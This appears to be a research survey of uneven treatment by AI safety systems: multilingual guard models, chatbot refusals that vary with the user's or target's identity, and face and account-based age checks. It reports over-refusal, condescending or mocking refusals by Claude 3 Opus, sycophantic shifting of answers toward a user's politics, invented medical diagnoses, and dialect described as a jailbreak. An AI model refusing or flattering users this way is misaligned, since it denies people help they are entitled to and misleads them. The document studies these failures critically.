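The simplest remedy is to translate each message into English before the guard checks it. The English scores in UbuntuGuard suggest how much a perfect translation could help. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard would gain about 19 points compared with working entirely in African languages, while PolyGuard would lose almost three. Real gains would probably be smaller. The test's African-language conversations began as English text, so they are likely to be easier to translate back than messages people write themselves. Translation is also worst for some of the languages where it is most needed. Translations into Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi, scored close to zero on an automated check, and Abdullahi and colleagues dropped the language from their evaluation.

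An easier step is to leave the user's message untranslated and write only the safety policy in English. Of the 15 models in UbuntuGuard, 11 scored higher this way than with a policy in the African language. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score rose from 52.0 to 81.5. In five of six comparisons in Mozilla.ai's test, Glider's average scores were also closer to the human reviewer's when the policy was in English. An English policy doesn't help the guard understand the message, and it didn't help every model, but an operator can try it without new training.

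Training on local data has improved how well models detect unsafe prompts. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on examples of suitable answers and refusals, which raised its F1 at telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. The same training raised another small model's English score from 41.8% to 82.0%, though it made that model worse at naming the type of harm. Azime and colleagues also built a guard with only 270 million parameters that performed competitively with ShieldGemma, which is about 30 times its size but averaged only 53.1% in African languages. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so the gains might be smaller on messages from real users.

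Multilingual guard models have had mixed results in languages with little training data. *CREST* (2025) was trained on 13 languages with plenty of data and is meant to cover 100. In its developers' tests, it did nearly as well in low-data languages outside its training set as in those it was trained on. Qwen3Guard, another multilingual guard, scored about 22 points lower on UbuntuGuard when all the text was in an African language. Support for many languages therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in all of them.

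Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that training guards for many languages may have weakened them in English, because PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed the most violations there. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, since they didn't compare either guard with an English-only version of itself. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter guard on data written directly in each language. Its average F1 of 0.82 on six existing multilingual tests was the highest of the 13 guards they compared. However, its false alarm rate on *BabelSafe*'s disguised prompts was 19%, compared with 5% for a smaller version that caught far fewer of the harmful ones.

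For now, a strong general-purpose model is often a better guard than a specialised one in languages with little training data. In *AfriGuard*, the open model that best distinguished safe from unsafe prompts, with an average F1 of 90.6%, was a general-purpose model that its developers had adapted to African languages. It has 9 billion parameters, so a service with a modest budget could run it. Its own answers were much less safe in African languages (55.1 out of 100) than in English (77.4), so it is more promising as a guard for another chatbot than as the chatbot itself.

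## Chatbot refusals that change with who the user seems to be

A guard model checks a chatbot from outside, but developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot trained this way can still refuse a harmless request (over-refusal) or carry out a harmful one.

A chatbot's refusals can depend on which group the user belongs to or which group the request is about. In the first case, a chatbot might explain how a nuclear reactor works to an American but refuse to explain it to a woman from Iran. In the second, it might write insulting jokes about French people but not about Mexicans, whoever is asking. The two are easy to confuse because many tests describe a person in the prompt without making that person the user.

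Some older chatbots treated users very unevenly. Several newer open models have smaller gaps, but there is little evidence about newer commercial ones. Uneven treatment of targets has appeared more consistently.

### Early results from GPT-3.5

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) had ChatGPT write short self-introductions for users of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and political views, and for fans of every team in the National Football League. They opened each test conversation with one of these introductions, followed by a sensitive request, such as asking how people cheat on tests. They sent more than 225,000 requests and used GPT-4o to identify the refusals.

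GPT-3.5 refused 76% of requests for right-wing arguments or policies when the user was a liberal and 44% when the user was a conservative. It refused 68% of requests for left-wing ones from conservatives and 40% from liberals. This resembles sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what the user seems to believe. Refusals also varied with the user's favourite football team. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the more closely refusals for users who supported that team matched those for conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

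The percentages are higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused after some introductions but not others. The comparison between liberals and conservatives is still fair.

GPT-3.5 also refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often for women than for men, for younger users than for older ones, and for Asian-Americans than for other ethnic groups. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on political requests. Each group had only five introductions, and when Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same ethnic group, these refusals differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political requests did not. The wording of a few introductions could therefore explain part of the gap between men and women.

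### Sixteen models and fifteen personas

In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues tested whether such effects hold across models. They gave 16 open models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate a text's politeness and rate its offensiveness. The researchers phrased each of these three tasks in nine ways and tested a random sample of the combinations. They counted every refusal as a false alarm because the tasks are harmless.

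On average the models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness questions and 14.7% of the offensiveness questions. The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. The table shows refusal rates on the offensiveness task.

| Model family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 87.4% (Llama 2, 13B) | 0.1% (Llama 3.2, 3B) |
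| Qwen (Alibaba) | 17.3% (Qwen1.5, 32B) | 0% (Qwen2.5, 32B) |
| Gemma (Google) | 0.2% (Gemma, 7B) | 13.2% (Gemma 2, 9B) |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable. In the Llama and Qwen families, this is partly because the more capable models refuse almost nothing, so they can't refuse one group much more than another. Gemma moved in the opposite direction. All 16 models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for large commercial chatbots.

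Some models seem to have reacted to the mention of race itself, refusing often for White personas as well as Black ones. Llama 2 13B refused 73.5% of the logic questions when the prompt mentioned a Black person, 48.7% when it mentioned a White person, and at most 11.2% for any other persona. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 20% to 23% of the time for Black, White and Asian personas, 5.3% for a woman and 1.7% for a man. On average, though, Black personas drew somewhat more refusals than White ones.

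The study provides less evidence about users than its title suggests. A typical prompt asks whether "a Muslim person" would classify a text as offensive, so the persona is a third party whose opinion the model has to predict. Declining to generalise about what Muslims find offensive is arguably reasonable. The software also counted any reply beginning with "no," as a refusal, although that is a natural way to start answering such a question.

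Phrasing mattered more than its last-place ranking suggests. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness questions when it could answer freely, and almost none when told to reply only with a label. Chat users usually let a model answer freely, so a test that allows only labels could miss most refusals.

### Stated identity and dialect

Few people tell a chatbot their race, but many reveal something about their background by how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two signals by giving two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics and asking for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English,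 Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English.

Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, although the prompts differed by only one word. Writing in dialect did not lead to a similar increase in refusals. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react to explicit identity labels and that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

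The study's own counts support a more modest conclusion. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit, and the user who claimed to be White received the most of these (15). The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Evasions by Gemma 3 | Approximate share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 | 28% |
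| Stated White or Singaporean identity (two versions combined) | 848 | 19% |
| African American English, no biography | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 1% |

One of the unfinished sentences was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Asking for the rest of it is a sensible reply, so many of these evasions look more like confusion than caution. Evasions were several times as common when the prompt included any biography. Without a biography, African American English drew slightly more evasions than standard English. Using it therefore got around the safeguards only in comparison with prompts that included a biography. Dialect made little difference here, although it sharply raised false alarms in one of the external filters for image prompts.

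But confusion doesn't explain the gap between the Black and White biographies. Black users who mentioned their race to this model would get useful answers less often, whether or not safety training was the cause.

### Gender in GPT-4V

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal as Silence*, asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to label the person in a photo as female or male. An earlier version of the study, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), reports that the researchers used 630 photos and 21 prompts, one with no persona and twenty that combined four gender identities with five racial groups. GPT-4V refused significantly more often when users said they were transgender or non-binary than when they said they were men or women.

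The photos and the available labels stayed the same, so the stated identity caused the difference in refusals. The prompt asked GPT-4V to complete a sentence on the user's behalf, choosing only between "a female" and "a male". It is less clear why identity mattered, but safety training may have made the model more likely to refuse when answering would mean imposing that choice on a transgender user or speaking for one. Even if the training was well intended, the tool works less often for transgender users.

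### Less educated users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) provides the clearest case of over-refusal that harms the user. The researchers put short biographies, which varied the user's education, command of English and country, before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They ran the questions four times on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

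Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of the questions when it was given no user biography. Being foreign or less educated had little effect alone, with refusal rates of 3.8% for highly educated foreigners and 3.0% for less educated Americans, but the rate for less educated foreigners was 10.9%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than they refused someone with no biography.

43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Claude also withheld answers from less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the 9/11 attacks, though it answered the same questions correctly for other people.

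Accuracy also fell, partly because each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Claude scored 95.6% on the science questions with no biography, but 69.3% when one biography described a less educated Iranian. It scored 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian.

The exact figures depend heavily on the biography used. Claude scored about 80% on the science questions with two biographies of less educated Iranians, ten points higher than with another. Llama 3 scored 67.4% with a biography of a highly educated American written by GPT-4, and about 90% with biographies of highly educated Americans that the researchers adapted from university websites. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found no systematic difference between generated and human-written biographies, but a single biography can evidently shift a score by more than most of the study's group differences. The finding that Claude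 refuses some users more often is more convincing, because it is based on an average over several biographies and both sets of questions.

### Requests about a group

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) studied how refusals vary with the group a request targets, rather than with the user. They inserted each of 41 group names into 800 harmful requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve education or healthcare, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models should refuse these requests, so a low refusal rate for a group means weaker protection for it.

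| Trait of the target | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexuals |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists |

The main exception was GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender. Chatbots rarely refused requests that attacked people of certain nationalities or religions, but they often refused many more when the requests specifically attacked transgender people of those nationalities or religions.

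Khorramrouz and Levy argue that guardrails should respond to the content and intent of a request, not the group it names. One objection is that stereotypes about Mexicans do more damage than stereotypes about the French. Facebook's researchers made this argument from severity about hate speech. It might justify stricter treatment of borderline jokes about some groups, but it is a poor reason for a chatbot to write an article claiming that any group is unworthy of healthcare.

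Harmless requests about a group can draw too many refusals as well. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates. A sister model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who simply expressed pride in being Jewish. (In that prompt, the user and the target belong to the same group, which must be common in real conversations.)

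Llama 3.1 8B refused many harmless prompts about Jews, yet it still produced harmful content for 0.19% of the hostile prompts about them. That was one of its higher rates, compared with 0.04% for Muslims, though these rates are all tiny. The largest failure was in Airavata, an Indian model, which complied with 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities. Across the 21 models, refusing harmless prompts and carrying out harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

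Images and medical questions give similar results. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to describe people in pictures. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. Four other models, including GPT-4o mini, refused for at most 2.2% of any group.

In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to diagnose patients from scans or skin photos but did not attach the images. The models should have refused, but they often invented a diagnosis. In six of the nine combinations of model and image type, refusal depended on how the prompt described the patient. For Claude and skin photos, the association between description and refusal was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts said an image was attached and required a fixed answer format, which may have raised the rate of invented diagnoses, but these instructions were the same for every patient.

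Refusals may depend more on the social group in a question than on the persona. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that the social group was a dominant influence on refusals in all four models it tested, while personas mostly reduced refusals in two of them. However, the personas were roles for the model to play, not descriptions of the user.

Refusals also vary by chance. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that when GPT received the same image-editing request five times, its decision to refuse could change from one run to the next. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt only once, but chance should mostly average out over their 800 prompts per group. A single pair of screenshots showing that a chatbot refused one group and not another proves very little.

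### How a picture of the user could affect refusals

A language model converts the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, activations for requests the model goes on to refuse tend to lie further along one direction than activations for requests it answers.

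*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, divides what a model may infer about a user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. It reports that each kind of information has its own subspace, a small region with a few dimensions, rather than all four sharing one general "type of user" direction. Just as a position on a map takes two numbers to record, what a user seems to know or believe takes several.

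The researchers found that a prompt's position along directions in these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse it. Pushing the activations along these directions also changed the profile that the model inferred for the user. These results suggest that a biography, a stored memory or perhaps a favourite football team may shift the model's internal picture of the user, which then makes refusal more or less likely. The prediction doesn't prove that this picture affects refusal, because whatever makes a prompt look risky could affect both.

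Better evidence for that step comes from emotion. *EmoRSS* (2026) starts from the finding that emotional wording can make models refuse harmless requests. The method compares activations for plain and emotional versions of the same requests to estimate how far emotion moves them towards refusal. It then reverses that movement:

new activation = old activation − strength × estimated shift

This reduced over-refusal, and the model still refused harmful requests. The same correction might work for a shift caused by nationality or education, but *EmoRSS* covers only emotion.

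### When a chatbot should adjust to the user

Treating users differently is sometimes appropriate. Developers want a chatbot to respond differently to a 14-year-old than to an adult, and some estimate users' ages for this purpose. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 already treated teenagers differently. Users aged 13 to 17 received the fewest stock refusals ("I'm sorry, but…") because the chatbot more often steered them gently to another subject. Counting only stock phrases would have made it seem most permissive with these users.

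A user's trait can reasonably affect a refusal if it changes how much harm an answer is likely to do. Age often does, and so does a stated plan to hurt someone. Of the four kinds of information in the persona study, intent is the most relevant to whether a chatbot should refuse. Nationality is almost irrelevant when the question is about anatomy. Education is a less obvious case, since someone with little schooling may need a simpler explanation or a clearer warning, but neither need justifies withholding the answer.

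Claude 3 Opus sometimes justified its refusals by saying it didn't want to mislead the user, even though it gave other users the correct answer. It seems to have misapplied a sensible rule against guessing when someone may rely on the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may reward models for withholding information in this way, but they didn't test this.

### What is known about current models

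Evidence on whether current models refuse some users more than others is thin. Of the studies of users above, only the one by Haq and Saldías tested models released after 2024, two fairly small open ones. One never refused, and the other mostly evaded the task instead of refusing.

There is more evidence on how newer commercial chatbots treat the people a request is about than on how they treat users. In *Hearsay*, GPT-5.4's refusals varied with the description of the patient, who wasn't the user, for all three types of image. None of these studies shows whether a current Claude model still refuses less educated foreign users more often, as Claude 3 Opus did.

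The tests of users also rely mainly on written profiles, and real users differ from these profiles in ways that could widen or narrow the gaps. ChatGPT wrote the introductions for the GPT-3.5 study and explicitly mentioned gender for women but not for men. A real user's background usually emerges gradually over many conversations. The profiles are more realistic than they were in 2024 now that chatbots can remember earlier conversations, because a stored note that the user is an Iranian farmer could have much the same effect as a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a study in which people entered test questions into their own ChatGPT accounts, and performance also fell when the model had personal information. That supports the general concern about personalisation but doesn't show which groups lose most.

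GPT-3.5 used to refuse to give users arguments they were likely to disagree with. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that newer models can answer both sides and still shift their answers toward what each user already believes. The study asked ten models, three of them closed commercial ones, about contentious political topics, using 2,700 user profiles that varied ideology, race, gender, age and education. Every model with enough data gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals, and every model gave more conservative answers to self-described conservatives. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than the other traits. Swapping a term in the question, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", also reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

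## Age checks for online services and chatbots

Age is one trait that developers deliberately let affect a chatbot's answers, so they have to work out which users are children, as social networks and online alcohol shops do. Checks based on how people look or behave make mistakes on both sides of the age limit. If software overestimates the ages of girls from one region, it lets more of them through as adults, and fewer young women from there have to show ID. Underestimating a group's ages protects its children well but restricts more of its adults.

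Face-based age checks have improved a good deal since 2024, but most still miss more girls than boys, and several of the better ones miss African girls most often. Much less is known about checks based on behaviour, including the one in ChatGPT.

### From a face to a decision

An age estimator is a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. It estimates the age, in years, of the person in a new photograph. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need to identify the person, and the operator can delete the photograph afterwards.

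The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests developers' age-estimation software on millions of government photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the first report in NIST's current series, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) warn that this is the wrong measure for an age check because it counts overestimates and underestimates equally, while only a large overestimate lets a child through.

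A shop that must turn away under-18s can't accept everyone who looks 18, because many 17-year-olds do. British shops deal with this by asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID, a policy known as Challenge 25. Software can follow the same rule by accepting people whose estimated age is at least 25, the challenge age, and sending everyone else to a further check. The seven years between the legal limit and the challenge age are called the buffer.

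NIST uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite way from most filters. Its "false positive" is a minor whom the software judges old enough, which counts as a miss in this report. Its "false negative" is an adult whom the software sends to a further check, which counts as a false alarm.

### Misses by age, sex and region of birth

In May 2024, the best of six algorithms missed 4.7% of 17-year-olds under Challenge 25. This figure is an average across boys and girls from six regions, based on good photographs taken in immigration offices. Later that year, Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported a best rate of 2.4% on what appears to be the same measure. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The fall from 2.4% to 1.7% is within the margin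 of error, but the overall fall from 4.7% is substantial. The lowest rate in 2026 came from the German company Dermalog, whose algorithm submitted in 2023 missed 13.4%.

Results vary widely around the averages. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds that each of three algorithms in NIST's 2025 results judged to be 25 or older. All three algorithms come from established suppliers, some of which have since submitted newer versions.

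| 17-year-olds, by region of birth | Idemia-001 | Innovatrics-001 | Yoti-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African girls | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| East Asian girls | 2.3% | 1.4% | 12% |
| East European girls | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| East African boys | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| East Asian boys | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| East European boys | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 12 groups tested | 2.4% | 4.8% | 6.7% |

Idemia's and Innovatrics' algorithms both missed West African girls most often, at rates of 9% and 22% respectively. Across ages 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 algorithms in the 2025 results missed girls more often than boys. Miss rates also rise steeply with age. Innovatrics-001 missed 0.7% of 14-year-olds and 4.8% of 17-year-olds, so a test with many younger teenagers can make software look better than it is.

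These gaps differ so much between products that they can't simply reflect how people age. Dermalog's first algorithm missed 31% of East European girls aged 17 and 7% of West African girls, the opposite of the usual pattern. Neurotechnology's first algorithm judged 84% of West African boys of that age to be at least 25. Its second algorithm cut this to 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys hardly changed, going from 36% to 37%. Hanaoka and colleagues expected such differences because each developer trains on its own collection of photographs, and different groups may be scarce in each.

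NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It leaves out countries such as the United States, Britain and France, where birthplace is a poor guide to ancestry, so the figures don't directly describe Black Americans or British Asians. Some groups are also fairly small. The 2024 report included 316 West African boys aged 17, compared with 1,563 East Asian boys. But the 22% miss rate for West African girls, with a margin of about four points, is too far from the other groups' rates to be explained by sampling error.

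Photo quality also affects accuracy, and a selfie taken in a bedroom is unlikely to be as well lit as a photograph taken in an immigration office. Yoti-002, a slightly older algorithm than the one in the table, missed 6.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 on office photographs and 19.6% on webcam pictures from border crossings. Idemia-001's miss rate rose only from 1.2% to 1.5%.

One of NIST's summary figures probably understates the problem. It combines the miss rates for different ages and is meant to give 17-year-olds the most weight, on the assumption that they are the most likely to try to get past a check. NIST published a figure of 1.1% for Innovatrics-001. That figure, like those for several other algorithms, can be reproduced from the rates by age only if 14-year-olds get the most weight, so the weights seem to have been applied backwards. The weights NIST describes give about 3.8%. A buyer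 who saw only the 1.1% figure would have little reason to suspect that one group's miss rate is twenty times as high.

### What a wider buffer costs adults

An operator can protect more girls by raising the challenge age. The next table shows the effect of raising it from 25 to 28. The figures for minors cover ages 14 to 17 and those for adults ages 18 to 71, with every year of age counted equally.

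| Algorithm | Boys missed at 25 | Girls missed at 25 | Girls missed at 28 | Adults challenged at 25 | Adults challenged at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-001 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| Innovatrics-001 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 12.1% | 19.7% |
| Yoti-003 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 15.2% |

With Idemia's and Innovatrics' algorithms, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 gives girls slightly better protection than boys had at 25. For Innovatrics, this means 20 fewer misses per 1,000 girls and 76 more challenges per 1,000 adults. Yoti's algorithm needs a higher challenge age than 28. At 31, it would challenge 21.6% of adults, more than twice as many as at 25.

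The algorithm Innovatrics-001 misses West African girls more often than girls as a whole. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 cut its average miss rate for 17-year-olds from 4.8% to 0.9%. If the rate for West African girls fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 22% to about 4%, still far above the rate for most groups of boys at a challenge age of 25. To protect these girls equally, the operator would have to raise the challenge age further. At 31, the algorithm would challenge 27.3% of adults, and the published averages don't show whether even that would be enough.

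More accurate software would do little to reduce the share of adults challenged if the challenge age stayed the same. With a challenge age of 25, a perfect estimator would still challenge everyone aged 18 to 24. Those ages make up seven of the 54 years in NIST's adult range, or 13.0%, which is the same as Idemia's figure. With a challenge age of 28, a perfect estimator would challenge 18.5%, compared with Idemia's 19.0%. Nearly all the false alarms therefore come from the buffer between 18 and the challenge age, and they fall on young adults. A service whose customers are mostly in their twenties would challenge a much larger share of them than these percentages.

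Better software benefits adults only if operators use it to lower the challenge age. In 2024 the best algorithm needed a challenge age of 29 to keep the average miss rate for 17-year-olds at 1%. Idemia-001 achieves a rate of 0.7% with a challenge age of 28. However, operators can lower a single challenge age only as far as the group with the highest miss rate allows. Setting a separate challenge age for each group would avoid this limit but would mean treating customers differently by sex or origin.

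People of the same age also face extra checks at different rates. At a challenge age of 25, Innovatrics-001 accepts about 25% of West African women aged 18 and 0.7% of East European men aged 18, so about three-quarters of the women and almost all the men have to prove their age some other way. The overestimates that leave West African girls less protected also save some slightly older women from having to find an ID. Entrust's Onfido algorithm may show a similar pattern. In the 2026 results, it wrongly classed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men as too young, according to Biometric Update, which doesn't report by sex how often it accepted people who were too young.

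### ChatGPT's age predictor

ChatGPT can be used without a camera, so OpenAI estimates users' ages from their accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that a model would estimate whether a consumer account belonged to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, when its user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. ChatGPT turns on teen protections if the model predicts that the user is probably a minor, and defaults to a safer experience if OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age or has incomplete information.

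This default works like the buffer in a face check. It should reduce the number of teenagers who get the adult version, but it also gives the teenage version to adults whose behaviour reveals little about their age. These adults probably include people who have new accounts or rarely use ChatGPT.

The teen setting reduces content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or violent role play. In August it became a separate version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes added features such as homework reminders, which guide students towards step-by-step help when they seem to want a quick answer. An adult placed in the teen version by mistake keeps the account, so the harm is usually smaller than that of a ban. Still, a crime novelist might lose help with a violent scene, and a nurse studying for an exam might get guiding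 questions instead of the answer she wanted.

In October 2026 news outlets, including the newspaper Emarat Al Youm in *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026), reported further details from OpenAI's support page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The page adds the general topics a user discusses to the list of signals. According to the page, the prediction can also override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. An updated prediction may therefore move an adult who has used the full version for months into the teen version.

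Signals like these could easily produce uneven errors. Teachers, parents and mature students may be mistaken for teenagers because they talk about schoolwork. A teenager who mostly asks about tax or car repairs, or who shares an account with a parent, may look like an adult. Error rates could also differ by country, because school hours and bedtimes do. These are guesses, and OpenAI's January announcement, August launch post and help page give no error rates for the predictor, overall or by group. The August post points to new evaluations of how OpenAI's models treat under-18s, but those test the answers teenagers receive, not whether the predictor recognises them as teenagers.

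OpenAI's silence on this has been harder to defend since November, when it published recall by race for its child abuse image classifier. Measuring the age predictor's accuracy is difficult because OpenAI doesn't know most users' true ages. Most accounts with verified ages belong to people who chose to verify them, and these people may differ from other users. But OpenAI could invite a random sample of users to confirm their ages and publish the results with that caveat.

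Correctly predicting that a user is a teenager helps only if the teen setting works. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the campaign group Common Sense Media in which an adult posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent's. After she had talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, the parent had received no alert. Some other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted an hour, also without an alert. These failures were not caused by wrong age predictions, so a teenager whose age was predicted correctly could be left just as unprotected.

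### Australia's under-16 rule

Most teenagers who use ChatGPT can keep an account with restrictions. In Australia, by contrast, the law has required major social networks since December 10, 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. It also forbids them to make a government ID the only way to prove age.

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the rule had a large effect, but says little about its accuracy. Many children have several accounts, so the total can't be converted into a share of children. It also includes accounts removed by mistake and leaves out under-16s the platforms never noticed. Australian journalists found some of these children within days, including some who had passed a face check. Their stories show that the checks missed some children,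 but not how often this happened or whether some groups of children got through more often.

The law also makes a large buffer difficult. With a limit of 16 and a seven-year buffer, a platform would have to challenge nearly everyone aged 16 to 22, including many schoolchildren who have no driving licence. With little or no buffer, group differences in the estimates matter far more. Cognitec's latest algorithm, for example, made the top five in NIST's Challenge 25 test, but Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that the company's algorithms judged more than half of West African 16-year-olds to be over 18. Software with that tendency would probably let many West African 15-year-olds keep their accounts.

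The same article is about age assessment of asylum seekers in Britain, where such an error is worse because a child whom software misclassifies as an adult may lose the care owed to children. The average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa is 4.6 years, according to Home Office figures.

Australia had some warning in 2025, when a government-commissioned trial of age-check technology reported that face estimates were less accurate near the age limit for non-Caucasian users and for girls and women. Most people wrongly blocked by face checks will be 16 or 17, since few 30-year-olds look 15. Adults are more at risk from checks on behaviour, because an old account that shows teenage interests could belong to someone of any age. To know how often either group is wrongly blocked, the regulator would need platforms to report successful appeals alongside removals, and to test a sample of the accounts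 they did not remove.

### Identity documents as an appeal

Companies usually respond to concerns about false alarms by pointing to their appeals process. An adult placed in ChatGPT's teen setting can verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the ID. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on the account.

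This is a good remedy for an adult with a passport and a phone, because it takes a few minutes and settles the question permanently. The selfie option also helps people without documents if they clearly look like adults. Those who look young are the most likely to need an ID as well, because the selfie check has the same problems as other ways of estimating age from a face. Persona is not among the developers in NIST's 2025 results, and OpenAI doesn't state on its pages how old a user has to look to pass.

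OpenAI has also narrowed its promise to wrongly restricted users. In January it wrote that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By autumn its help page carried the caveat that verification "availability varies by account". OpenAI guarantees that adults can verify at any time if an updated age prediction has moved them out of the full version. Anyone else has to check whether the option is available to them, which could leave out an adult whose account has been in the teen setting since it was opened.

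Many adults lack a suitable document. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in Africa and South Asia. In the United States, researchers at the University of Maryland found in surveys that Black and Hispanic adult citizens were much more likely than White ones to have no current driving licence. Some of these people have a passport or another card that Persona accepts, so the share who can't appeal at all is smaller. But the document has to be valid and legible, with a full name, date of birth and clear photo. Persona also compares the photo with a selfie, so people whose appearance has changed, including some transgender users, may have trouble.

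Others have documents but are reasonably afraid to upload them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had breached an outside company that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, many of them from people appealing a decision about their age. Persona's seven-day limit would make a similar breach less damaging because there would be fewer images to steal. But it won't reassure everyone, and someone who has asked a chatbot about an abusive partner, an abortion or their immigration status has more reason than most to avoid linking their name to the account.

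What matters for equal protection is how many adults remain restricted after appeals:

adults still restricted = adults wrongly restricted × (1 − share who appeal successfully)

This can reverse the original gap. With Innovatrics-001 and a challenge age of 25, about 993 of every 1,000 East European men aged 18 and 750 of every 1,000 West African women aged 18 have to show further proof. If 95% of those men and 70% of those women have a document and are willing to upload it, about 50 of the men and 225 of the women would remain locked out. These percentages are invented, but a much smaller difference would also reverse the gap. If 95% of the men succeeded, women would be locked out at a higher rate whenever fewer than about 93% of them succeeded.

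An appeal system of this kind also produces misleading records. In the example, the company would log about 943 successful appeals from the men and 525 from the women, and could easily conclude that its check was harder on the men. The records also omit missed children, since a 15-year-old who has passed as an adult has no reason to appeal.

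## Filters that block legitimate specialists

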